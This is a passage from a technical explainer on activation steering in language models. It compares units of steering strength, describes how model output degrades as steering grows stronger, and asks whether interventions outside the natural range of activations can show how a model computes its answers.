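The unit also doesn't tell a reader how long the edit was. On Templeton and colleagues' rescaled activations, a typical norm is √D, where D is the number of dimensions. A clamp to k times the maximum M therefore adds this share of a typical norm to a token where the feature is inactive:

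share of the norm = kM/√D

If a model had 4,096 dimensions and a feature's maximum were 12, clamping to ten times the maximum would add 120/√4,096 = 120/64, or nearly twice the norm. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for the bridge feature, because the company did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

A clamp sets the feature's value in the SAE's reconstruction, but the encoder might compute a different value from the edited activation. For an active feature, the encoder would give f + (c − f)(e · d), where c is the clamped value and e is the feature's encoder vector. This equals c only if e · d is 1. If e · d were 0.8, the encoder would give 82 after a clamp from 10 to 100. So anyone checking a clamp against the feature's natural activations should run the encoder again on the edited activation.

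### Contrasts, standard deviations and percentiles

The natural contrast is a unit of length computed from differences among several classes of text. For its generated diagnoses, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* uses the median length of the differences that separate the disease categories at the steered layer. Unlike a multiple of the difference of means, this unit is the same for all directions, so a category with an unusually short difference gets the same length of edit as the others, which may be several times the length of its own difference.

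The length of a contrast depends on the choice of classes. Heart disease and lung disease probably lie closer together than heart disease and football, so a paper that used both medical and sports classes would have a longer contrast and would report the same edit as a smaller share of it. A dose of 0.55 contrasts is hard to interpret unless the paper names the classes.

Expressing steering strength in standard deviations doesn't require classes. The strength is the length of the edit divided by the standard deviation of the projections onto v in a reference set. This measures the edit against ordinary variation along that direction, which a share of the norm can't do. The result depends on the reference set, and how often projections reach four standard deviations depends on how heavy the tail is, as in the invented example.

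Percentiles describe where a token's projection ends up, not how far it moved. They suit clamping best, because a clamp sets the final projection. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 study of the direction associated with a chatbot's default persona, uses a percentile as a limit on projections. Percentiles are of little use for measuring very strong steering. In the invented example, final projections of 20 and 200 both exceed every value in the reference set, so they have the same percentile.

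### One edit in every unit

In the invented example, adding 40 along v moves the average token from 2 to 42. Converting this to some units requires a few more invented numbers: v comes from a difference of means of length 8, the median contrast among related concepts is 10, and the model has 4,096 dimensions.

| Unit | Size of one unit | The same edit in this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient on a vector of length 1 | 1 | 40 |
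| Multiple of the difference of means | 8 | 5 |
| Scale with the two means at −1 and +1 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of the average norm | 100 | 0.4 |
| Share of the token's own norm, for a token of norm 80 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Share of the natural contrast | 10 | 4 |
| Activations rescaled to an average squared norm of 4,096 | 1.56 | 25.6 |
| Standard deviations of the natural projection | 3 | 13.3 |
| Multiple of the natural maximum, for an average token | 19 | Ends at 2.2 |
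| Percentile, for any token | n/a | Ends above every natural value |

Readers would probably take "0.4" for moderate steering, but not if the same steering were stated as "13 standard deviations". The second figure better describes the change along v, because the average token ends at more than twice the highest projection in the reference set.

The edit lengthens an average token's activation from 100 to about 108. When the next layer scales it back to 100, the projection only falls from 42 to 38.7, which is still twice the natural maximum.

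The first eight rows convert into one another by multiplication or division alone. For example, if a paper reports λ = 5 and a vector length of 8, multiplying them gives the 40, and dividing that by the average norm gives the 0.4. Converting the last two rows, or comparing any row with a clamp, also requires the token's starting projection, because clamping to 42 adds 40 to a token whose projection starts at 2 but only 23 to one that starts at 19.

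None of these units reflects how many token positions or layers the researcher edits. Kwon adds the vector only at the last token position, where the model predicts the next word. The clinical experiment did the same when the model answered with a letter, but steered every generated token when the model wrote out a diagnosis. Edits at different layers also accumulate, because the residual stream is a running sum. If a researcher adds 4 units along v at each of ten layers, a paper could truthfully report "strength 4", although the edits add 40 units in total, apart from whatever the layers in between do in response.

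### Why a modest share of the norm can be extreme

The gap between 0.4 and 13 comes from the number of dimensions. Take d directions at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, an activation's squared norm is the sum of its squared projections onto them:

‖h‖² = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_d²

Now average both sides over many tokens. If the activations are centered, meaning that their average is the zero vector, the average of each squared projection is the variance along that direction. The variances therefore add up to the average squared norm, which is about N² when norms are similar. If the activations also spread evenly over all directions, each variance is N²/d, so the standard deviation along any direction is

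σ = N/√d

An edit equal to a share a of the norm has length aN. Dividing by σ gives

edit in standard deviations = aN ÷ (N/√d) = a√d

With 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64, so adding half the norm is an edit of 32 standard deviations and adding a tenth is an edit of 6.4. Half the norm is about 14 standard deviations with 768 dimensions and 64 with 16,384, so two models steered at the same share of the norm may receive edits of quite different sizes in standard deviations.

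In the example, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 100/64 ≈ 1.56, which would make the edit of 40 equal to 25.6 standard deviations. The measured standard deviation is 3, so the edit is actually 13.3 standard deviations. Real activations violate both of the formula's assumptions, in opposite ways.

First, activations are not centered. If every activation contains the same large offset, the offset adds to the norm without adding to the spread. When the offset accounts for half of the average squared norm, the standard deviation along a typical direction falls from 1.56 to 1.10, so an edit of a given length is more extreme than the formula suggests.

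The other assumption, even spread, fails because researchers don't choose directions at random. They choose ones along which activations differ between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. If a share r of the texts has the property and the two averages lie a distance Δ apart, the variance along the line between them is

σ² = (variance within the groups) + r(1 − r)Δ²

If a set contains equal numbers of activations from two groups whose means are Δ apart, the standard deviation along the difference of means is at least Δ/2, no matter how tightly each group clusters.

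Published numbers suggest that this matters more than the offset for some steering vectors. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors from refusals and compliant answers, and those for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had lengths from 2.4 to 5.4 near the middle of the model. Bhandari and Wade reported a mean norm of 9.4 at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. If activations were spread evenly across the model's 4,096 dimensions, that norm would give a standard deviation of about 0.15 in any direction. On the balanced examples used to compute each vector, the actual standard deviation along the vector must be at least half its length. That minimum ranges from 1.2 to 2.7, which is 8 to 18 times the value for an even spread.

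A typical effective dose in that model was 5.7 units, or about 61% of the norm. The formula turns this into 39 standard deviations. Measured against the balanced examples, it is at most 2 to 5. (The norm and the vectors come from different texts, so these are rough figures, but a factor of ten leaves room for error.)

The balanced examples are not ordinary text, though. If only one text in a hundred had the property, the gap between the groups would guarantee only that the standard deviation is at least about a tenth of Δ, or 0.24 to 0.54. The same 5.7 units could then be as much as 11 to 24 standard deviations. The formula is a useful warning that a small share of the norm may be extreme, but it can't replace measuring the spread along the direction on a stated reference set.

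Differences in spread may also explain why models tolerate some directions better than others at the same length. An edit of fixed length could be many standard deviations along one direction and few along another. When *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* steered the pretrained Gemma-3-4B at strength 100, the correct category's direction raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.006, while random directions of the same length lowered it by 0.035. Kwon compared the steering direction with an equally long one that favors opening words such as "Congratulations". The direction for opening words left only 2 of 24 replies coherent in Qwen2.5-7B but all 24 in Llama-3.1-8B. Neither paper reports the spreads, so this explanation is a guess, and the model may instead respond more strongly to some directions than to others.

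### Two conclusions that depended on the unit

The same raw steering strength can be a much larger intervention in one model than in another. In the clinical study, the median contrast was 18.1 units long in Qwen3-8B and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B, so adding 10 units amounts to 0.55 of the median contrast in Qwen but only 0.015 in Gemma. Matching 0.55 in Gemma requires about 367 units, more than three times the largest value in the earlier sweep.

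This is why the raw dose carried over from Qwen changed hardly more of Gemma's diagnoses than a random direction did. At 0.55 of the contrast, 118 of Gemma's 1,624 diagnoses changed, which is between the 74 and 136 changes in two Qwen models at doses of 0.55 to 1.77.

The better unit showed that the edit had an effect, but not that the effect was useful, because many changes canceled out. The share of diagnoses in the correct category rose by 1.2 percentage points, or about 20 answers, and a gain that large could arise by chance about 8% of the time. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* recommends reporting the number of changed answers beside every steering effect, so that readers can tell an edit that did nothing from one whose effects canceled out.

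The contrast's length also casts doubt on the earlier comparison by letter. If Gemma's contrast was about as long at the layer used there, its maximum strength of 100 was 0.15 times the length of its contrast, while the best strength for Qwen3-8B, 30, was about 1.7 times the length of its own. Gemma's gains could then be smaller because its edit was about eleven times weaker relative to the contrast. But the layers differed, and contrasts tend to grow with depth, so the true gap in relative strength may have been smaller.

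In *Genesis Steering* the unit would change which vectors look best. Bodin and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and searched for the lowest dose that switched the model's answer to a prompt between refusing and complying. They then converted these doses to multiples of the original vectors:

c = αs/‖v‖

Here v is the unscaled vector and α is the dose as the paper states it. The paper states doses on the scale of an earlier layer, then multiplies them by the scalar s, the ratio of the two layers' median norms, so that a dose remains the same share of the norm. For Tülu-3-8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, s is 1.36, so a stated dose of 5 adds 6.8 units. Adding 5 instead would steer 26% too weakly.

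The vectors for Tülu had lengths from 2.8 to 5.9. If the shortest and the longest both switch an answer at 6.8 units, the shortest needs a multiplier of 2.46 and the longest only 1.15. The longest would seem more than twice as efficient, although both edits move the activation equally far. Bodin and colleagues found that the dose in units of length varied little between vectors, so ranking them by multiplier would mostly rank them by length.

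Vector length also affects scores that measure an effect per multiplier. Braun ranks behaviors by how steeply the model's preference for the matching answer rises as the multiplier goes from −1.5 to 1.5. If two vectors had the same effect per unit of length but one was twice as long, the longer one's slope would be twice as steep. Dividing each slope by the vector's length would remove this difference. The undivided slope measures the effect of adding the average difference between two answers, which may be what a user of the vector wants to know, but it can't show that one direction is inherently more effective than another.

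Comparing two directions at equal length isn't entirely fair if activations vary more along one than the other, because the same strength is then a different number of standard deviations for each. The clinical study compared its SAE-based directions with plain differences of means at the same layers and strengths. In Qwen3-8B at strength 30, the SAE-based direction raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.038 and the plain one lowered it by 0.005. Comparing each direction at the best of several strengths largely solves the problem without any conversion. The plain direction's best result over four strengths was a gain of 0.003, so the SAE-based direction is probably better here, although the strengths were about a factor of three apart and the plain direction could peak between two of them.

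## What happens to a model's output when steering is too strong?

As steering strength rises, a model's output usually passes through the same stages. At first nothing visible changes, then the intended concept or behavior appears. At higher strengths the model starts to invent facts, ignore the question or score worse on tests, and eventually it repeats a few words over and over. These stages start at different strengths for different models, directions and even prompts.

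### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

To repeat the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration in an open model, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward the Eiffel Tower. The tower feature, in layer 15 of 32, had a maximum activation of 4.77 in its training data. When they added 8 units of the feature's direction and asked the model who it was, it described itself as a large metal structure. At 11 units it produced repetitive nonsense. But when they asked for business ideas, adding 8 units had no obvious effect, and adding 11 produced an answer that clearly mentioned the tower.

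They then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, followed the instruction and was fluent. The best strength was about half the typical activation norm at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's natural maximum. Weaker steering left the answers almost unchanged. With stronger steering, mentions of the tower became rarer again and the output turned into strings such as "E E E E E". Even at the best strength, the grades averaged only about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency.

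"Half the norm" is a rough figure, based on norms of about 15 measured on the opening lines of *Moby-Dick*. The same edit would be 80% to 100% of the norm using Bhandari and Wade's mean of 9.4 for Llama-3.1-8B at nearly the same depth.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet at five and ten times their maximum. For the tower feature in Llama, that would be 24 to 48 units, but Llama produced almost nothing but nonsense above 20. Claude may tolerate stronger steering because it is larger. The difference could also come from measuring strength in multiples of a feature's maximum. The tower feature's maximum is about a third of the activation norm, so ten times the maximum is more than three times the norm. If the bridge feature's maximum in Claude were only a twentieth of the norm, ten times that would be half the norm, which is about where steering worked in Llama.

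Clamping the tower feature made the model mention the tower more than adding to it did, without lowering the other grades. One plausible reason is that the feature activates by itself once the model has written about the tower. Adding a fixed amount then raises the activation on those tokens further, while clamping does not. Adding was more effective in an earlier benchmark on Gemma models, so clamping's advantage may not carry over to other models.

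### Losses on tests and in summaries

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested more features in less detail. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, using nine steering factors from −20 to 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For all 29 features, accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The range was similar on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge. Accuracy was estimated from ten sampled answers per question, so noise could hide a small loss inside the range.

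Durmus's *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) gives an example of output getting worse as steering gets stronger. The prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse, and the steered feature concerned awareness of gender bias. At a steering factor of 0, the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it completed the sentence with "she" and added a comment on gender in nursing. At 12, it rambled about women in elementary teaching and didn't complete the sentence.

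Steering also had unintended effects inside the safe range. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased a measure of gender bias by 10%, but also increased age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9%. Good accuracy on a knowledge test therefore doesn't mean that steering changed only what was intended.

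Anthropic calls the range from −20 to 20 arbitrary and does not relate the factor to the features' natural activations. For details of the method, it cites Templeton and colleagues, who stated clamps as multiples of a feature's maximum activation. If the factor is also such a multiple, values between 1 and 5 are within the safe range but above any activation in the data. If it is a fixed length, every feature received an edit of the same size, and it is less surprising that all 29 had the same limit. The researchers suggest that adding a feature may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model, but they did not measure this and leave it as a question for future work.

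Multiple-choice tests can miss damage that shows up in longer text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They computed difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, each from 100 pairs of texts, and multiplied them by strengths from −5 to 5. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, a strength of 1 raised the average for the smallest Llama model's news summaries from −0.08 to 0.20, and a strength of 2 raised it to 0.79.

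Beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in all the models. At first, the summaries contained invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths, they just repeated words related to the steered property. The effect on the steered property could also reverse. In one experiment, topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 but were lower at 5 because the text had become incoherent.

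Steering toward toxicity broke down earliest. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries became much worse above a strength of 1, but it wrote nothing toxic below 2. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Differences in vector length could also contribute, because they did not rescale the vectors before multiplying them by the strength. Vector length could also help explain their finding that larger models tolerate stronger steering, since a strength of 2 may not be an equally large edit in two models.

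They also tried steering only when it was needed. At each token, they projected the activation onto the line through the two group averages and skipped the edit if the projection already lay beyond the average for the target behavior. This reduced the damage but also weakened control over the behavior.

Some behaviors don't follow the usual course. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model that can use tools and ask its user questions. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strengths, and at high strengths the model settled into a different, stable way of behaving. For persistence and caution about risk, stronger steering only suppressed the model's questions to the user, without replacing them with another action at any strength.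 Testing a single strength can miss these patterns.

### What the theory predicts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived some of these patterns mathematically for a much simpler model than a transformer. In their model, a concept is a set of tokens, such as all lowercase letters, and each token belongs to exactly one concept. Each text contains tokens from only one concept, and the next token is more likely to come from that concept than it would be after a text from another concept. The model stores one vector for each text and turns it into token probabilities with a linear map and a softmax. They assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

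The steering vector is again a difference of means. For each token z, M(z) is the average log-probability of z after texts with the concept minus its average after texts without it. A high M(z) means that the token is typical of the concept. Since the map is linear, adding α times the steering vector adds αM(z) to the token's score, up to a constant that is the same for all tokens. The new probability is therefore

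p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens)

Suppose we steer toward joy, and the next token has a 5% chance of being "joyful" (M = 2), a 15% chance of being "pleasant" (M = 1), and an 80% chance of being one of many other words (M = 0).

| Strength α | "joyful" | "pleasant" | All other words | Both joy words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 20% |
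| 1 | 23% | 26% | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 59% | 24% | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 99% |

"Pleasant" becomes more likely and then less likely, because "joyful" grows faster and takes probability from it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and stronger steering raises that average. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest M, which keep falling. Tokens of the target concept peak later than other tokens.

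The probability of the concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve as steering strength α increases. In the example, it is already 83% at α = 2, and stronger steering mostly reduces the variety of joyful words. A score based only on whether the text is about joy would be higher at α = 4 than at α = 2, even though the model would write "joyful" nearly every time.

The third result concerns cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a text. It rises when the model predicts the text less well. For small steering strengths α, the increase is proportional to α², so doubling the strength about quadruples the increase. The increase cannot be negative, because a model that has learned the data perfectly can only get worse at predicting it.

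A real transformer rescales its activations, which limits the effect of very strong steering. As α grows, the steering vector makes up a larger share of the rescaled activation. Eventually the original text has no influence, so the model predicts the same next token after any prompt and cross-entropy stops rising.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these results on eleven language models and twelve concepts. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text and in every case found the predicted U-shaped curve around zero steering strength, flattening at large strengths. Individual tokens also showed the predicted peaks. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for math.

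The S-shaped curve for the concept was less reliable. For some layers and concepts, a range of steering strengths made a dash or a period the most likely next token, and the text degenerated without being about the concept. The tokens that came to dominate matched the extremes of M only when the last layer was steered. An edit to an earlier layer passes through further computation, which the simple model leaves out.

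The theory gives no safe value for the steering strength α, because α multiplies a vector of arbitrary length. Its practical advice is to find the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then search below it for the strongest effect with an acceptable increase in cross-entropy.

### Answers that start over

Steered models sometimes drift off topic and then return to the question while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, and added an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. In one case, with a feature for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible answer. A judge model scored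 the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1% of their answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, not answers that drifted back to the topic without comment.

McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each feature, at the level where first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. This defines strength by its effect on the output instead of by any property of the activations. When they varied the strength around this level in Llama-3.3-70B, successful restarts were most common slightly below it, and at higher strengths the answers broke down into repetition. The share of restarts that led to a better answer peaked at 83% with somewhat weaker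 steering. The model needs to go visibly off topic before it starts over, but it must still be able to write a coherent correction.

In this second experiment, every feature received the same steering strength, and restarts peaked at 2.7% of answers, down from 7.4%. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the drop to that strength being too high for some features and too low for others.

A model can start its answer over because the text so far is off-topic, without detecting any edit to its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic beginnings of steered answers and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had written them itself. The model started over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Steering therefore makes it harder for the model to start over and correct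 itself.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The steered model's continuation scored 54.5 out of 100 after its own correction, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic text, and 8.7 with no text to continue from. The wording of the correction may help more than other on-topic text does, or the model may counteract the steering in some way. As a result, the average score at medium strengths can mix answers that stayed off topic with a few that recovered.

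### Is it the size of the edit or the concept?

Strong steering may damage the output in two ways. It may push activations out of their natural range, so that later layers receive inputs unlike anything in training. Or it may strengthen the concept so much that it crowds out everything else the model would have written. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simple model has no later layers that could fail, yet its cross-entropy still worsens and its output collapses onto a few words, so crowding out is enough to cause both effects.

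This makes cross-entropy on ordinary text a poor test of which explanation is right. A model that outputs text about the Eiffel Tower in every context will predict an encyclopedia article badly even if all its activations are natural.

Prompting is a better comparison, because a prompt can make the model express a concept without anyone editing its activations. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the researchers also told the unsteered model to mention the tower in every answer. It scored 1.55 out of 2 for fluency, against 0.78 for the model steered by adding the feature, and it also scored better on the other two grades. The model can evidently keep talking about the tower without writing broken sentences, so at least this loss of fluency comes from how steering produces the concept.

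Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, favor the first explanation. For each question, they paired an answer expressing the concept with one expressing its opposite. They used the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to measure the model's preference for the concept, and the sum to measure whether it could still give a valid answer. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference changed linearly with steering strength at first and then leveled off, while the sum was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

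They attribute the decline to activations leaving the region that the model learned to handle, and a formula based on this idea fitted nearly all the curves very closely. But they assumed that the distance from that region grows with steering strength and did not measure it. Their formula also has several adjustable constants, so it would fit many smooth declines whatever the cause. The sum can also fall harmlessly, because a steered model may prefer a third answer that is just as good as the two in the pair.

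To separate the explanations, one can add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. It moves the activation equally far but represents no particular concept. If it does as much harm as the steering vector, the harm comes from the size of the edit, but if it does much less, the direction matters.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model away from making things up and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy; a value of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The study computed one steering vector from activations at the end of the prompt and another from activations during the response.

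| Strength | Six random vectors | Vector from the prompt | Vector from the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| −0.5 | 4.86 to 4.90 | 5.23 | 7.99 |
| −1 | 5.12 to 5.21 | 7.28 | 48.17 |
| −1.5 | 5.67 to 5.85 | 13.85 | 276 |

At −1.5, the random vectors raised cross-entropy 16% to 19% as much as the vector from the prompt, and 4% to 5% as much as the vector from the response. If all these vectors had the same length, size alone would account for only a small part of the damage. The vector from the response steered less effectively than the one from the prompt but did much more harm, which is hard to explain as too much of the intended effect. It probably disturbs other things the model needs.

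However, a random direction may be too weak a comparison. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a typical random perturbation lies in directions that don't affect the output, at least for small edits. If these are shares of the squared length, the part that affects the output is only about 24% to 37% as long as the whole vector. For that part to be as long as a steering vector that lies entirely in directions that affect the output, the random vector would have to be roughly three to four times as long as the steering vector.

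This also limits how well natural ranges can predict damage. In the earlier invented example, an edit of 40 units was 13 standard deviations along the steering direction. Along a typical random direction, where activations vary less, the same edit would be about 26 standard deviations. Yet random edits seem to do less harm, even though they are more unusual. An edit far outside the natural range therefore causes damage only if the later layers respond to its direction.

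Another concept's direction is a stricter control than a random one, since later layers presumably respond to it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used both kinds of control, at the same length as the intended vector. They measured how much each vector helped the model give the right answer in a word task, as a fraction of the improvement from copying in activations from a correct run at all later layers. In Llama, the intended vector reached 0.82 and no other direction exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector reached 0.54 and a random one only 0.18, but three other meaningful directions reached 0.61 to 0.67. With only the random control, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task. These figures measure the intended effect, but the same controls would be just as useful for measuring damage.

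Comparing steering vectors at the same multiplier can mislead when the vectors differ in length. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* concludes that coherence depends on the direction of an edit as well as its size, partly because the model's output collapsed under the deference vector at a multiplier of 3 but not under the autonomy vector. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long (28.54 versus 10.58), so the size of the edit could explain the collapse.

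*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) compared several ways of choosing a steering vector. Perplexity began to climb at a scale of about 40 for all of them, which suggests that the vector's size matters. Below that scale, steering directly with an SAE feature disturbed the model more than the other methods did, so direction mattered too.

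*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares the perplexity and MMLU accuracy of models under different steering methods, including ones that preserve the activation's norm, after adjusting the methods to reach the same concept score. If one method then does more damage than another, the reason can't be that it raised the concept score more.

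## Can an intervention outside the natural range show how a model works?

Researchers also edit activations to find out how a model reaches its answers. Broken output shows that something went wrong, but fluent output can be misleading. Suppose a researcher adds a direction to the activations and the answer changes exactly as predicted. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes unless the later layers treat the edited activation as they would treat a natural one. An activation outside the natural distribution could lead to the predicted answer by a route that the model never takes on ordinary text.

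### How far common interventions move activations

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) checks whether three widely used interventions produce representations that diverge from the natural ones in Llama models. One adds a difference of means in an experiment on how the model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. Another replaces each activation with its SAE reconstruction.

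*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes interchange interventions. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, then replaces part of the base run's activation with its value from the source run. If the model follows the algorithm the researcher has in mind, its output should change as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. The paper's method, distributed alignment search, uses training to find the directions along which to swap.

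For every edited activation, Grant and colleagues had a natural one that the edit was supposed to imitate. They measured the gap between the two sets with the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. For two sets of equal size, it is found by pairing the points so that the total distance is as small as possible, then taking the average. If natural projections are 0, 2 and 4 and edited ones are 1, 2 and 9, the best pairing moves the points by 1, 0 and 5, so the distance is 2. Grant and colleagues used whole activations instead of single projections.

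Two sets of natural activations also differ somewhat, so the paper used the distance between them as a baseline. All three interventions produced larger distances. The paper stresses that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their published conclusions wrong. The distance is measured in the model's own units, so it can't be compared between models without rescaling. It is also an average, so a few extreme edits can produce the same figure as many small ones.

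In the SAE result, the reconstruction alone moves the activations, without steering. Templeton and colleagues avoided this part of the problem by adding the SAE's error back, so the only remaining change is the one to the clamped feature.

### The right answer by the wrong route

To show how divergence can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a network small enough to check by hand. It receives an activation with four numbers and computes three units:

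u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the two class-B activations gives the last two rows of the table.

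| Input | Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

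Both answers flip from B to A, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would see a complete success and could not tell the two cases apart. In case 2, the flip comes from u₁, which also responds to a natural class-A input. In case 1, it comes entirely from u₃, which is zero for all four natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call a unit like u₃ a hidden pathway, because it is inactive on natural activations and affects the output only under the intervention.

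Grant and colleagues do not compare these activations with a natural range, but their numbers make it easy to do. The dot product of each activation with the difference of means is 0.5 for both class-A inputs, 0 for case 1 of class B and −0.5 for case 2. The natural range is therefore −0.5 to 0.5. After the edit, case 1 is at 0.75, outside the range, and case 2 is at 0.25, well inside it. (Dividing the vector by its length, about 0.87, would multiply all these numbers by the same factor, about 1.15.)

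Adding only a fraction of the vector shows where each flip begins.

| Share of the vector added | Case 1: dot product | Case 1: score | Case 2: dot product | Case 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The score in case 2 rises from the start. The score in case 1 stays at zero until the dot product passes 0.5 and u₃ becomes active. If the researcher scales the vector so that case 1 stops at the edge of the natural range, the false flip disappears, so a range check along a single direction would have caught this failure. With these weights, the flip happens to start exactly at the edge of the range, but in another network a hidden pathway could open earlier or later.

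Grant and colleagues use a different check, moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The flip disappears, and they conclude that the divergence caused it. But the edited activation in case 2 moves to the same point and its flip disappears too, although case 2 never used the hidden pathway. The network gives that point a score of zero even though it is the average of the two class-A activations. Evidently, a network can respond to a mixture of natural activations differently from how it responds to the natural activations themselves.

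A hidden pathway can also leave the answer intact in one context and change it in another, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioral change. They add an answer C to the network and a number c that stands for the context. The scores are now

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

and a tie goes to the earlier letter. For the edited case 1, A and B tie at 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network therefore answers A, as intended, as long as c is at most 0.75. Above 0.75 it answers C. On natural inputs u₃ is zero, so C scores only c − 1 and cannot win until c exceeds 1.25. Between those two values, the edit produces an answer that no natural input would get.

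A researcher who ran the experiment only at c = 0 would not see this. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, but acknowledge that nobody can test them all.

### Unnatural combinations of natural values

Checking the range along one direction at a time can miss activations whose individual values are natural but whose combination isn't. In Grant and colleagues' simplest example, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the center, one activation is at (r, 0) and another is at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r). Both coordinates are within their natural ranges, but the point is √2 ≈ 1.41 radii from the center, outside the disc.

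If a model's natural activations fill a convex shape, swapping coordinates between them can provably produce a point outside that shape, unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For any other convex shape, enough swaps of single coordinates guarantee such a point. For a ball, one swap between two activations can't go beyond √2 radii from the center, but combining coordinates from many activations can go much further. In 4,096 dimensions, a point with every coordinate at its natural limit lies 64 radii from the center.

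Measuring the distance from the center would catch the disc example, but it isn't a complete remedy. Another of Grant and colleagues' networks computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

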